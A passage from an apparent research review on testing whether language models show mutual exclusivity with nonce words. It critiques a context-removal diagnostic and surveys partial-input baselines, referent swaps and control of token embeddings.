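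Work on logic suggests that entanglement of this kind can be reduced. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether arguments were valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises even if it is false. Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61% of those with false conclusions, such as "Some dogs are cats". The model's internal direction for "valid" was similar to its direction for "true", and adding the "true" direction to its vectors could change its judgment of validity.

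But when the model wrote out its reasoning first, it correctly judged 93% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding vectors designed to separate the two concepts. Rodriguez and colleagues measured an immediate "Yes" or "No", and Cacioli measured the next word, so neither test let a model write out its reasoning first.

### Where the similarity comes from

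Similarity and structure may be hard to separate because models learn one from the other. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested this with invented names for both things and properties. They arranged eight invented things in a family tree and gave those on the same branch some properties in common. They then mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary training text of existing models. No sentence mentioned the categories. One further property, P, appeared with only one of the things, and the researchers measured whether the model extended it to that thing's closest relative, E:

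advantage = ln p(P | E) − average of ln p(C | E)

Each C is a property the model had learned for a single, more distant thing. The full measure also averages over several sentence frames.

The advantage became positive during training, so the models extended P along the tree. It disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. The closer two things were in the tree, the more alike the models' internal vectors for them became. After training, a standard clustering method could recover the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's vectors alone, which it could not do before.

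In a model like this, similarity between vectors may be how the model stores category membership, so the question of which of the two it used may have no clear answer. Misra and Kim suggested something close to this for word classes. But Sobotka and colleagues did not alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed, so they have not shown that similarity caused the generalisation. They also found that a few examples in the prompt could override the learned grouping, so a model's stored similarities do not fully determine its answers.

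### Does this apply to mutual exclusivity?

The case that similarity and structure work together applies only in part to mutual exclusivity (ME) tests, because the similarity in those tests is of a different kind. Models learn from text that corgis are like dogs. This is real evidence that the two share properties, so using it is sensible even when it leads to mistakes. In Cacioli's test, the relevant similarity is between the starting vectors of "wug" and "dax". Any such similarity is no evidence that the dax is the wug, so a model that relied on it would be right only by accident.

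The joint view can explain Cacioli's results without denying that the model makes inferences. Suppose that mentioning the dog raises the log-probability of "dog" by 1.5 nats through priming, and that the model's inference that the dax is probably not the dog raises the log-probability of "dax" by 0.5 nats. The lead of "dax" over "dog" then falls by one nat even though the inference was correct.

A defender of the similarity view can reply that nothing in Cacioli's data requires that extra 0.5, and that one could explain away almost any failed test by assuming a hidden inference. This reply is strong for Cacioli's small models, which also showed priming with familiar nouns, whose vectors no experimenter had chosen. It is weaker for the nonce tokens, because Cacioli chose their starting vectors so that they would not be systematically similar to one another, and reports no cosines to show how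 similar they were.

Those who think models track reference can reply that models sometimes rely on structure alone. Feng and Steinhardt reversed a model's answers without changing a word of the text, so word similarity could not have caused the change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found several mechanisms combining in a single answer, sometimes adding to and sometimes suppressing one another. Those mechanisms used position, an exact word and a pointer, and none needed the words to be similar. Models may therefore mix similarity with structure when they judge what corgis are like, but not when they work out who owns what. To find out which happens with a nonce word, an experimenter would have to vary its vector and its referent independently.

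## What removing the context does and does not prove

In Cacioli's test with nonce tokens, the apparent mutual exclusivity (ME) grew stronger when the text left out the dog and mentioned only the wug. By Cacioli's rule, the effect therefore can't have come from a choice between the two objects. But leaving out the dog also removes the priming of "dog", the rival answer, so it helps to compare all the combinations of the two nouns.

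### Four conditions in one table

Apart from the version with the order swapped, the conditions differ only in which of the two nouns the first sentence mentions:

| | No wug | Wug | Change from adding the wug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 3.1 | 6.0 | +2.9 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 2.7 | +2.0 |

The following analysis is not Cacioli's and uses only the published averages. ME makes a prediction about the last column. A learner can conclude that the dax is not the dog, and must be the other thing, only if there is both a dog and another thing. The wug should therefore help "dax" more when there is a dog in the text than when there isn't. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction:

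(2.7 − 0.7) − (6.0 − 3.1) = −0.9 items

ME predicts a clearly positive number, and this one is negative. However, raw counts are a poor measure of a shift in preference when they are close to their minimum or maximum. If a model already answers "dog" in nearly every item, a moderate shift towards "dax" may change few answers, while the same shift would change more if the two words were about equally likely to begin with.

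Comparing odds instead of counts reduces this distortion. A count of 6.0 out of 8 means the odds of "dax" winning are 6.0 to 2.0, or 3. Adding the wug multiplied the odds by 4.7 when there was no dog and by 5.3 when there was one. The interaction is the difference between the natural logarithms of these two multipliers, which is about +0.1 in log-odds.

Log-odds also fit the simple formula from the case for similarity, in which each word adds its own fixed number of nats to the lead of "dax" over "dog". The counts record only whether each lead is above zero. If the leads follow a logistic (roughly bell-shaped) distribution around their average, with the same spread in every condition, the log-odds of the count are proportional to the average lead. Words that only add their own fixed amounts would then give an interaction of zero.

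Two independent effects, one from the wug towards "dax" and one from the dog towards "dog", would also give a count of 2.5 with both nouns present. The models scored 2.7 with the dog first and 2.3 with the wug first, an average of 2.5. This suggests that neither effect depends on whether the other noun is there. If excluding the dog had added a full unit of log-odds, the count would have been about 4.4.

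This looks like good support for Cacioli's reading, but it depends heavily on the smallest number in the table. Cacioli gives an overall average of 0.7 for the condition with only the dog, but approximately zero for all nine cells in the breakdown by model size and training length. Nine values that round to zero can't average 0.7. If the true average were 0.3, separate pushes would predict a count of only 1.2 with both nouns, and the observed 2.7 would mean an interaction of about +1.0, in the direction ME predicts. The published averages therefore can't rule out a modest exclusion effect. The log-probabilities of the individual items could rule it out, and they would avoid the problem of scale.

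The size of the interaction that ME predicts is also somewhat uncertain. Markman and Wachtel's children tended to resist a second name for a familiar object even when it was the only object in view. A model that did the same would also lower "dog" in the dog-only condition, and the interaction would not include that part of its exclusion.

### Why every p-value is 0.0312

Cacioli's statistical test compares two of the four conditions, the wug alone and the full context. In each cell, it applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to five pairs of scores, one pair from each of five models that differ only in their random seeds. The test ranks the five differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If removing the dog had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only one pattern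 has all five positive, so the smallest one-sided p-value that five pairs can give is 1/32, or 0.03125.

All nine cells reached this limit, which means that the wug-only score was higher for all 45 models. But the p-value would have been the same if the scores had differed by a tenth of an item each time. The sizes of the differences are much more informative. The average gap ranged from 2.5 items in one cell to 4.3 in another, out of a possible eight, so the effect is large as well as consistent. (A two-sided test would have given 0.0625 and missed the usual 0.05 threshold in every cell, but Cacioli had registered the direction in advance.)

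The agreement among 45 models is good evidence about how such models treat these eight items, but much weaker evidence about other nouns. More seeds would have produced smaller p-values without fixing this, because a new seed changes the model's random starting point but leaves the test items the same.

### What the scored answer leaves out

In Cacioli's main test, when the text labelled one of two familiar objects, the log-probability of its noun rose by an average of 0.58 to 1.49 nats, depending on the cell, which multiplies its probability by 1.8 to 4.4. The noun had already occurred once in that text, so this is only the effect of a further mention. In the nonce-token test, adding the dog to the first sentence introduces the object that ME is supposed to exclude, but it also gives the word "dog" a similar advantage.

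The answer that counts in favour of ME is also odd. The text ends with "the dax is the ___", and the model scores a point if "dax" is more probable than "dog", although "the dax is the dax" is uninformative. A model that had worked out which object the dax is would sensibly continue with "wug", but the comparison doesn't include that word. If a model gave "wug" a probability of 0.60, "dog" 0.02 and "dax" 0.01, the item would count against it even though it had found the right object.

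"Dax" also gets a boost from having just appeared in the question. Comparing conditions largely cancels this boost, but comparing a score with a fixed chance level, which Cacioli sets at four items out of eight, does not.

"Dax" and "dog" don't start out equally likely, so four out of eight is not the right baseline. "Dog" is a common word in speech to children, while "dax" has a vector based on a rare noun and a recent mention in its favour, and nobody can say in advance where these influences balance. The version without a first sentence gives a better baseline because it contains the same influences and no objects. The full context lowered the score by 0.4 items from that version's 3.1, but would seem to have lowered it by 1.3 if measured against four.

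### From a lost context to similar vectors

Even if the context contributed nothing, that would not show that similarity between the nonce tokens' vectors produced the ME-like answers. Cacioli concludes that this similarity fully explains them, but did not vary or report how similar the vectors of "wug" and "dax" were.

Cacioli's choice of vectors makes this gap more serious. Starting all the nonce tokens near the centre of the nouns would have bunched them together and inflated the priming between them, while fully random vectors would have been too far from any noun for a useful comparison. Cacioli therefore started from rare nouns, intending the vectors to be noun-like but "not systematically similar to each other".

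Yet the explanation works only if rare nouns in general are closer to one another than to "dog". Cacioli repeated the test with ten sets of starting vectors for each model, so a chance similarity between one "wug" and one "dax" should mostly average out. A general similarity among rare nouns is plausible, and anyone with the models could check for it in minutes.

Other explanations fit the same counts. For example, a strange word in the first sentence might lead these models to assign higher probability to all rare nouns, whether or not they resemble "wug", because a passage that contains one rare noun is likely to contain others. This would be a kind of context effect, but it would not depend on which object the dax is.

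It is also unclear which vectors to compare. GPT-2 is tied, meaning that it uses one table of vectors for both input and output, and Cacioli used the GPT-2 design without saying whether the models kept this feature. The published parameter totals suggest that they did not. In the smallest models, one table of vectors for 8,020 tokens has 1,026,560 parameters, and the rest of a standard GPT-2 network of the same dimensions has 809,728. The total is 1,836,288 with one table and 2,862,848 with two, and the second figure is exactly what Cacioli reports. The totals for the medium and large models also match two tables exactly, while the rough estimates in the pre-registration (2, 7 and 30 million) fit one. Cacioli attributes the difference between the estimates and the reported totals to the size of the vocabulary.

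The models may have had two tables by design, a script may have counted a shared table twice, or a table meant to be shared may have split in two during training. *Weight sharing on cuda*, a thread on the developer forum of the software library PyTorch, describes how shared parameters can become separate without warning when a user moves a model to certain hardware. Cacioli trained on an AMD graphics card through an interface called DirectML, which the thread does not mention, so this third explanation is only a guess. If it is right, even reading the training script would not settle the matter, because the script could specify a shared table and the model could still end up with two.

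The answer affects what "embedding similarity" means in this experiment. With one table for input and output vectors, a mention of "wug" can favour "dax" fairly directly. With two, the effect depends on how well the output vector of "dax" matches what the layers compute from the input vector of "wug", and the paper does not describe separate starting values for the output vectors. They probably did not keep their values from training, because training lowers the score of any token that never occurs, and "dax" could then hardly have beaten "dog" in six items out of eight. But the explanation depends on whether Cacioli set them to the same rare nouns as the input vectors or to something else.

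### When a model succeeds without the context

Researchers who build other language tests have removed parts of the input for years, a method they call a partial-input baseline, and have argued at length about what the results mean. The best-known version comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a hypothesis-only baseline as a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. These classifiers do better than guessing, even though the question makes no sense without a premise.

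Models can answer correctly without the context because the people who write test items leave traces of the answer in them. For SNLI, a large set of test items, paid workers read a caption and wrote one sentence, called a hypothesis, for each of three labels. Some words appeared more often with one label than with the others. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the hypotheses alone and another on the full items. The first was right 70% of the time and the second 91%. Guessing would give about 33%.

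Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer choices without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did better than they would have by always picking the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending without seeing the beginning for 58.5% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four choices per item.

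Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, studied Winograd schemas, the kind of pronoun puzzle that Eisenschlos and colleagues adapted for their invented words. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to choose whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Each puzzle has a twin in which changing one word, here "large" to "small", changes the answer. The researchers deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asked the model to make the same choice. A pair counted as solved only if the model got both twins right, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. The model solved 79% of the pairs with the full sentences and still solved 40% with the candidates deleted.

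Some of the puzzles were easier than their writers intended. In one, Sam has broken both ankles and is walking with crutches, and in a month or so "they" should be unnecessary. People call crutches unnecessary far more often than ankles, so a model can choose the right answer without using the rest of the passage.

A result like this shows that a model could pass the test without the missing part. Srikanth and Rudinger showed that it doesn't prove that models given the full input ignore that part. They picked items that a model could get right without the context, then rewrote the context by hand so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she crosses the Sahara on the ox's back. A model that relied only on the hypothesis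 would tend to repeat its old answer and get the new item wrong.

The model trained on full items mostly gave the new answer. On the rewritten SNLI items, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for items that went from "neither" to "true". So it used the context in most cases, even though its training data contained shortcuts that didn't require it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person practising exercises, who has to learn tricks if the context is missing but may learn to do the exercises properly if they are complete.

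Cacioli's diagnostic avoids part of this objection. Hypothesis-only baselines use a separate model that has never seen the full input, whereas Cacioli showed the same models every version of the prompt. The results are therefore evidence about those models and not just about the test items. But a model may still treat a cut-down prompt differently from a complete one. Balepur and colleagues found that Llama 2 could sometimes infer the missing question from the choices. They looked at 43 cases in which it wrote a question that one of the choices could answer and then picked the right choice. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original. In those cases, the model had used some reasoning to get the right answer, not just a superficial cue.

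Nothing comparable is likely to have happened with the nonce tokens, because "there is a wug" gives no hint that a dog is missing. Still, Cacioli's rule that an effect is not pragmatic if it survives the removal of its context is too strong in general. If "dax" still scores higher without the dog, a high score on the full test is no longer evidence of mutual exclusivity, but this doesn't show whether the model also uses the dog when it is present.

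### When a model fails without the context

The opposite result can be misleading too, because a model can do well on the full test and no better than chance without the context, yet still not use the context as intended. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building a dataset with one code letter in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where the pair of letters determined the label. For example, A with B meant "true", while A with F and C with B both meant "false". Neither letter reveals the label alone, so a model that sees only one part gains nothing from the code, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding the text.

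Real data contain milder versions of this. In SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues added one word, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had failed before. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "false", apparently because people who look at cameras in the training captions are usually smiling.

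A nonce-word test could go wrong in the same way. If the text always mentions the familiar object first and the unknown one second, a model that habitually chooses the second object will be right whenever both are present. Removing one leaves no second object, so the score falls, just as it would for a model that had reasoned about names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that large models retrieve items partly by position, so this is a realistic worry. Swapping the order, as Cacioli did, guards against this habit but not others.

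*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026), a later study by the same researcher, shows how a large drop can have an ordinary cause. It trained small models on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the last three invented words stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. In one version of the data, some nouns always went with the same shape and others always went with the same texture. For the texture nouns, the models preferred the right texture word in 98% to 100% of items when given the sentence frame, but in only 14% to 24% when given the noun without the frame, where guessing would give 50%.

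The models needed the frame, but Cacioli concludes that they used it as a template for which kind of word belongs in the gap, not to work out what sort of thing the noun names. A score below 50% also means that something biased them towards the wrong word, perhaps a tendency, learned from the rest of the data, to predict shapes.

The same caution applies to Eisenschlos and colleagues' puzzles with invented words. PaLM's near-chance scores without the definitions show that it used something in them, but not that it understood them, because a definition can contain a word associated with one of the two candidates.

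### When a model does better without the context

Removing part of the input normally lowers a score, as it did for SNLI and the Winograd schemas, but removing the dog more than doubled the score of Cacioli's models. This makes the result seem conclusive, because if the dog and the wug together were helping the models reach the ME answer, removing the dog should not have raised the score.

It could do so if priming outweighed the inference, as the joint view allows. With separate pushes of the size in the table, excluding the dog would have to multiply the odds of "dax" by more than 6.6 before the full context matched the wug alone. An exclusion effect of one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, would bring the full context up to about 4.4 items, still below 6.0, and the diagnostic would give the same result. So the improvement shows that the dog's overall effect was to make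 the ME answer less likely, but it can't show that every part of that effect did.

A fuller prompt can also be harder for a model to handle. On HellaSwag, Balepur and colleagues found that two of the models they tested, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better when they judged each choice separately than when they saw all four together. They suggest that these models struggled with the longer prompts. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) argue more broadly that a model's score depends on both what it knows and whether it can cope with the test. Developmental psychologists have long debated the same issue in children.

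The full context was unusual for Cacioli's models. Of the 893,989 sentences in their training data, only 524 contained two or more of the test nouns, and most of those contained expressions such as "kitty cat", which name one animal. The models therefore had almost no opportunity to learn what follows when someone sets two objects side by side. They had plenty of opportunity to learn that nouns recur, since a test noun had on average a 36% chance of appearing again within the next three sentences.

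This makes it more plausible that they had not learned ME at all. Cacioli's test with familiar nouns, which doesn't depend on invented vectors, also supports this. For a larger model, which has read many passages that contrast two things, a better score without the dog would be much weaker evidence that it had not learned ME. Priming from "dog" could still hide an inference, and removing the word can't separate priming from inference because it removes both the object and its name.

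## Changing the reference and the token instead of removing the context

An experimenter can change what the new word refers to instead of deleting "dog" from the text. If the model infers the referent, its answer should change. The experimenter can also keep the referent and change the new word's vector, in which case the answer should stay the same. A test that makes both changes independently can measure the effect of each.

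### Swapping the referent

Winograd puzzles, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, already come in pairs of sentences in which the pronoun has different referents. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) uses "special word" for the word that changes between the two sentences and "alternate word" for its replacement.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, swapped the two candidates and left the other words unchanged. In one puzzle, Emma keeps the ball instead of passing it to Janie, "although she saw that she was open". The first "she" refers to Emma, but after the swap it refers to Janie. A model that favours the name "Emma" gives the same answer both times and gets one version wrong. The swap made sense for 131 of the 273 puzzles. It fails for the one in which Sam has broken his ankles and walks with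 crutches, because the swapped version has him breaking his crutches and walking with ankles.

Trichelair and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of puzzles in which a model changed its answer after the exchange. The smallest GPT-2 was right 54.2% of the time both before and after, but it changed its answer in only 26.7% of the puzzles. These figures imply that it solved both versions of 23 puzzles, or 18%, whereas guessing would solve 25%.

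That score compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so a more probable name had an advantage in both versions. Consistency rose to 48.9% when the comparison covered only the words after the name. For the largest GPT-2 in the study, consistency rose from 45.0% to 63.4%. By the same arithmetic, that model solved 61 puzzles (47%) in both versions.

High consistency does not guarantee that a model tracks reference. A model that always picks the first name would choose Emma in one version and Janie in the other. It would be perfectly consistent, and it would solve both versions of every puzzle where the first name is the correct answer.

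Winogender, a set of similar puzzles for measuring gender bias, contained pairs with this flaw. In one pair, the first sentence has a counselor telling a patient about the counselor's duty to report certain issues, and the second has a patient telling a counselor about the patient's history. The pronoun refers to the first person mentioned both times. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) rewrote the puzzles in *WinoPron* so that both versions are identical up to the pronoun. The counselor always comes first, and informs the patient either that "his qualifications were in psychology" or that his insurance covered the cost. A model that always picks the first person mentioned gets exactly one of these right.

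Gautam and colleagues gave credit for a pair only if the model got both versions right, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. The best model, FLAN-T5-xl, scored 51.4%, although its accuracy on single sentences averaged 88.5% across the three grammatical forms of the pronoun. Errors in 11.5% of sentences can make at most 23% of pairs wrong, so the pair score should have been at least 77%. Credit for a pair must have required more than two correct answers, perhaps because a model had to be right under several wordings of the prompt.

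Even with the order fixed, a model could solve the pair by association, because qualifications go with counselors and insurance goes with patients. Exchanging the names prevents this, but the model could still use position. Changing the ending rules out position but not association, so a good test needs both changes.

Reversing the order of mention is a separate control, because the referent, and therefore the correct answer, stays the same. Tests of answer order routinely use this control. When a model compares two texts, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) counts it as consistent if it chooses the same text in both orders. In *SCORE* (2025), rearranging the choices in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, changed models' accuracy by 4% to 13.5%. Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B version by one point under one arrangement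 (70.5% to 69.5%) and by twelve points under another.

A model might also learn that a small change in wording always reverses the answer. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) guards against this with pairs that differ in one word but have the same answer. Each of these controls has a shortcut that passes it:

| Change to the text | What the answer should do | Shortcut that still passes |
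|---|---|---|
| Exchange the candidates | Change | Picking a fixed position |
| Change the ending | Change | Matching the ending to a candidate |
| Reverse the order of mention | Stay the same | Favouring one candidate's name |
| Change a word that doesn't affect reference | Stay the same | Ignoring the wording |

### Winograd pairs with invented words

In 2022, Eisenschlos and colleagues used pairs of this kind to write 496 puzzles with invented words, 180 from the original Winograd set and 316 from a larger collection called WinoGrande. In each pair, they replaced the special word with one invented word and the alternate with another, taking the definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For example, to "plest" is to be scared of something, and to "sparn" is to recommend it publicly. The city councilmen refused the permit because they plested violence, or because the demonstrators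 sparned it.

Given definitions and five solved examples, PaLM scored 78.6% on the Winograd puzzles and 68.5% on the WinoGrande ones. Without the examples, it scored 65.9% and 60.3%. It scored 88.4% and 78.2% when the text gave a synonym instead of a definition, and 95.6% and 85.8% with the original English words. Ten volunteers who read the definitions scored 91.7% and 83.3%. PaLM also did worse with longer definitions. So it could usually find the referent when it had a familiar word, and much of its difficulty was in getting a usable meaning from a definition.

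These scores count each puzzle separately, so a model that gets a share A of the puzzles right may have solved both puzzles in as few as 2A − 1 of the pairs or as many as A. For PaLM, that means between 57% and 79% of the Winograd pairs and between 37% and 69% of the WinoGrande pairs, where the upper figures are the published averages.

The pairs also change the invented word along with its definition. Using "plest" in both versions and changing only its meaning would be cleaner, because a model could not then get both answers right from the spelling or the order of the candidates. The spellings probably mattered little, since PaLM was near chance without the definitions. Eisenschlos and colleagues also repeated the test with five sets of invented words, and PaLM's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on one collection and 1.9 on the other.

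The definitions also describe concepts that already have English names, so a model could recall the familiar word and use it to solve the puzzle. The researchers wrote twenty puzzles around ideas with no single English word, such as wearing something for the first time (the Spanish "estrenar"). PaLM scored 76% on these. Twenty puzzles are too few for a precise comparison, but there was no sign of a collapse in accuracy.

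PaLM's results are now dated. *MAGNIFICo* (2023) tested 11 models from the following year on new meanings given in the prompt, and found that they failed badly when they had to learn several at once. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash read sentences that gave context for an invented verb, then said whether it described handing something over or moving along with something. Both were right on all 40 items, as was the older GPT-4o-mini. This shows that recent models can easily classify a new verb from its context, but the test did not ask them to choose between referents.

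### Exchanging and redrawing the token

If a model works out what a nonce word refers to, its performance should not depend on which nonce word is used. The simplest check is to swap two nonce words. "There is a dog and a wug. The dax is the ___" becomes "There is a dog and a dax. The wug is the ___", and a model that answered "wug" before should now answer "dax".

Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, introduced a measure of this called alpha-covariance. They worked with logic formulas, in which renaming the symbols changes nothing of substance. The measure is

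1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

where |P| is the number of renamed versions of a problem and |U| is the number of different answers left after translating each one back to the original names. It is 1 if the answer is always the same and 0 if every version gets a different one.

Alpha-covariance does not measure whether the answers are right. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for values that make a formula true. It succeeded 99.73% of the time, but its alpha-covariance with five symbols was 1.03%. Five symbols have 120 arrangements, so GPT-5.2 gave about 119 different answers to the same problem. Given its success rate, most of these must have been correct, which is possible because a formula can be true in many ways. A nonce-word test usually has one right answer, so if the answer changes when the tokens are exchanged, at least one answer is wrong. But a model that answered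 "dog" every time would score a perfect 1, so the test also needs a swap of referents.

Models can also learn patterns in how names are used in their training data. Işık and Li trained a model on solutions in which the symbols always first appeared in the same order. Its accuracy on ordinary test problems was 42%, compared with 96% for the same design trained on normal data. Randomly renaming the symbols during training raised accuracy to 94%.

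Exchanging two nonce words tests only the vectors they already have. An experimenter can also draw new vectors for every run. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) gives every token, including ordinary words, a new random vector for each training text. A token keeps its vector within a text, so the model can detect when a word recurs, but the token gets an unrelated vector in the next text. Işık and colleagues randomised only part of the vector. Their interchangeable tokens share a learned part, which marks them as the same kind of thing, and each has a random part that keeps it distinct. In a nonce-word test, the shared part could make every new token noun-like while the random part changed from run to run.

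If the results vary widely between draws, the vectors matter. If a model fails on every draw, the result is harder to interpret, because random vectors hurt pretrained models for reasons unrelated to reference, as the COGS results showed. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found that the ability to learn from context with arbitrary new tokens appears early in training and soon disappears. A fully trained model could therefore fail with redrawn vectors and still track the referents of words it knows.

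### Matching lengths and sharing one token

Vector length needs a separate control because it can still affect a candidate's score when nonce tokens are matched on cosine. Işık and colleagues scaled h and all the token vectors to length 1, so only the cosine determined the score. An experimenter who can't retrain the model can at least give every nonce token's vector the length of a typical noun's vector.

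Another option is to use the same placeholder token for every new word, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. During training, a model might read several sentences in which the placeholder stood for "ski" and have to predict another. In the next group of sentences, the placeholder stood for a different word, so its vector could not hold the meaning of any one word.

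Wang and colleagues tested the models with a new sentence containing the placeholder and four sets of example sentences, each for a different hidden word. They checked which set made the new sentence most probable. Because the placeholder is the same token in every set, any difference in probability must come from the context. Cacioli's test instead compares two tokens using the same text, so the lead depends on the difference between their output vectors.

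Small models trained from scratch on speech to children chose the right set 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The much larger Llama 3 8B, reading "dax" in place of every hidden word, scored 71%. Its score rose to 79% when the researchers adjusted only two of its vectors, one for the placeholder that marks a new word and one for a token that separates sentences.

But a model could use the context without using reference. Example sentences about skiing tend to mention snow, so a model could match the new sentence by topic. Wang and colleagues recognised this and added Kim and Smolensky's test of word classes, in which the examples and the new sentences have unrelated topics. Llama scored 64% with "dax" and 83% with the placeholder, against 50% for guessing.

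Wang and colleagues taught one new word at a time, a limit that matters for mutual exclusivity (ME). A text that contains both "wug" and "dax" needs two tokens, which again raises the question of how similar they are.

### Checking the new vectors

One useful check, however the vectors are made, is whether they resemble the vectors of real words. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) trained small networks on an artificial language, then tested them on sentences such as "All blickets wug", in which the noun and verb were new. The new words had random vectors, which overlapped with the trained words' vectors on a two-dimensional map and did not differ significantly from them in length (p = 0.85).

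Goodwin and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between new and trained words, with a standard deviation of 0.058. These figures can't both be right as stated, because a cosine lies between -1 and 1, and values in that range with an average of 0.999 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.045. The figures make sense as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. The average cosine would then be about 0.001, so the new words would be nearly at right angles to the trained ones, as expected of independent random vectors with a few hundred entries. This is a weak check, since random vectors would pass it whether or not they resembled words in any useful way.

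Goodwin and colleagues tested networks on 20 sets of new words that differed only in their vectors. "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" whatever the words mean, but one network averaged 56% accuracy on pairs with this relation, with a standard deviation of 20 points between sets. The same network was right 95% of the time overall on new combinations of trained words. These networks are old and small, but the method can be used on any model. If scores depend heavily on which nonce words a test uses, an average over one set is a poor guide to performance on others.

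Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, made more careful vectors. They studied how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". They first found a direction d in the embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They then drew 500 random vectors z with the same average and spread as those of real words, and replaced the part of each that lay along d with an amount α of their choosing:

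z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

Each nonce token came in versions that differed only along one direction. As α increased, all three models moved from "a" to "an". A vector alone can therefore determine the answer, at least when the choice depends only on the word itself.

Kim and Lee checked these vectors against real words in two ways. The first was the distance from the centre of the real words' vectors, and the second was the highest cosine with any word in the vocabulary. The averages were:

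| Model | Distance from centre, real words | Distance from centre, nonce tokens | Nearest-word cosine, real words | Nearest-word cosine, nonce tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.111 | 1.114 | 0.684 | 0.226 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.068 | 1.069 | 0.686 | 0.169 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.717 | 0.242 |

The nonce tokens were as far from the centre as real words but had no close neighbours. The lack of close neighbours helps a nonce-word test, because a token next to "cup" would inherit some of the behaviour of "cup", but it also makes the tokens not quite like real words, which usually have a close neighbour. Cacioli's explanation depends on the similarity between two nonce tokens in the same text, which neither number measures. Calculating it takes one more cosine for each pair.

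Testing a model's behaviour can reveal properties of a new word that the geometry of its embedding does not. Before testing word order with their invented verb, Misra and Kim confirmed that the model assigned it a higher probability in verb positions than elsewhere. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) made new French nouns by averaging the vectors of two similar nouns of opposite gender, such as "bague" (ring) and "bracelet". The average should be neutral, but the researchers still measured which gender the model favoured before it learned anything about the new nouns, and used ten that leaned towards each gender. The same precaution would work for a nonce word that leans towards one of two referents.

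### Crossing similarity with reference

An ME test can vary the referent and the vector together. For example, the text might read "The box holds a cup and the bag holds something new. The dax is in the ___". The cup already has a name, so a model that shows ME should answer "bag". Swapping "box" and "bag" makes "box" the right answer without adding or removing a word. Both possible answers are ordinary nouns, and the test needs only one nonce token.

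The experimenter also prepares two vectors for "dax", one closer to "bag" and the other closer to "box". If the vectors for "bag" and "box" are at right angles, with unit directions g and x, and r is a random unit direction at right angles to both, then

dax = 3 (0.6 g + 0.1 x + 0.79 r)

has length 3 and cosines of about 0.6 with "bag" and 0.1 with "box". Exchanging 0.6 and 0.1 gives the other version. Two referents and two vectors make four cells, and in two of them the right answer is the less similar candidate.

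Let L be the lead of "bag" over "box", ln p(bag) − ln p(box). With the strength assumed in the case for similarity, each cosine adds 3.6 times its value in nats, so the vector moves L by 1.8 nats in one direction or the other. Suppose also that reference, in a model that uses it, moves L by 1.5 nats, and that "bag" starts with a lead of 0.2 because it is a slightly likelier word. These invented numbers give:

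| Right answer | "Dax" is closer to | Similarity only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bag | bag | +2.0 | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| bag | box | −1.6 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| box | bag | +2.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| box | box | −1.6 | −1.3 | −3.1 |

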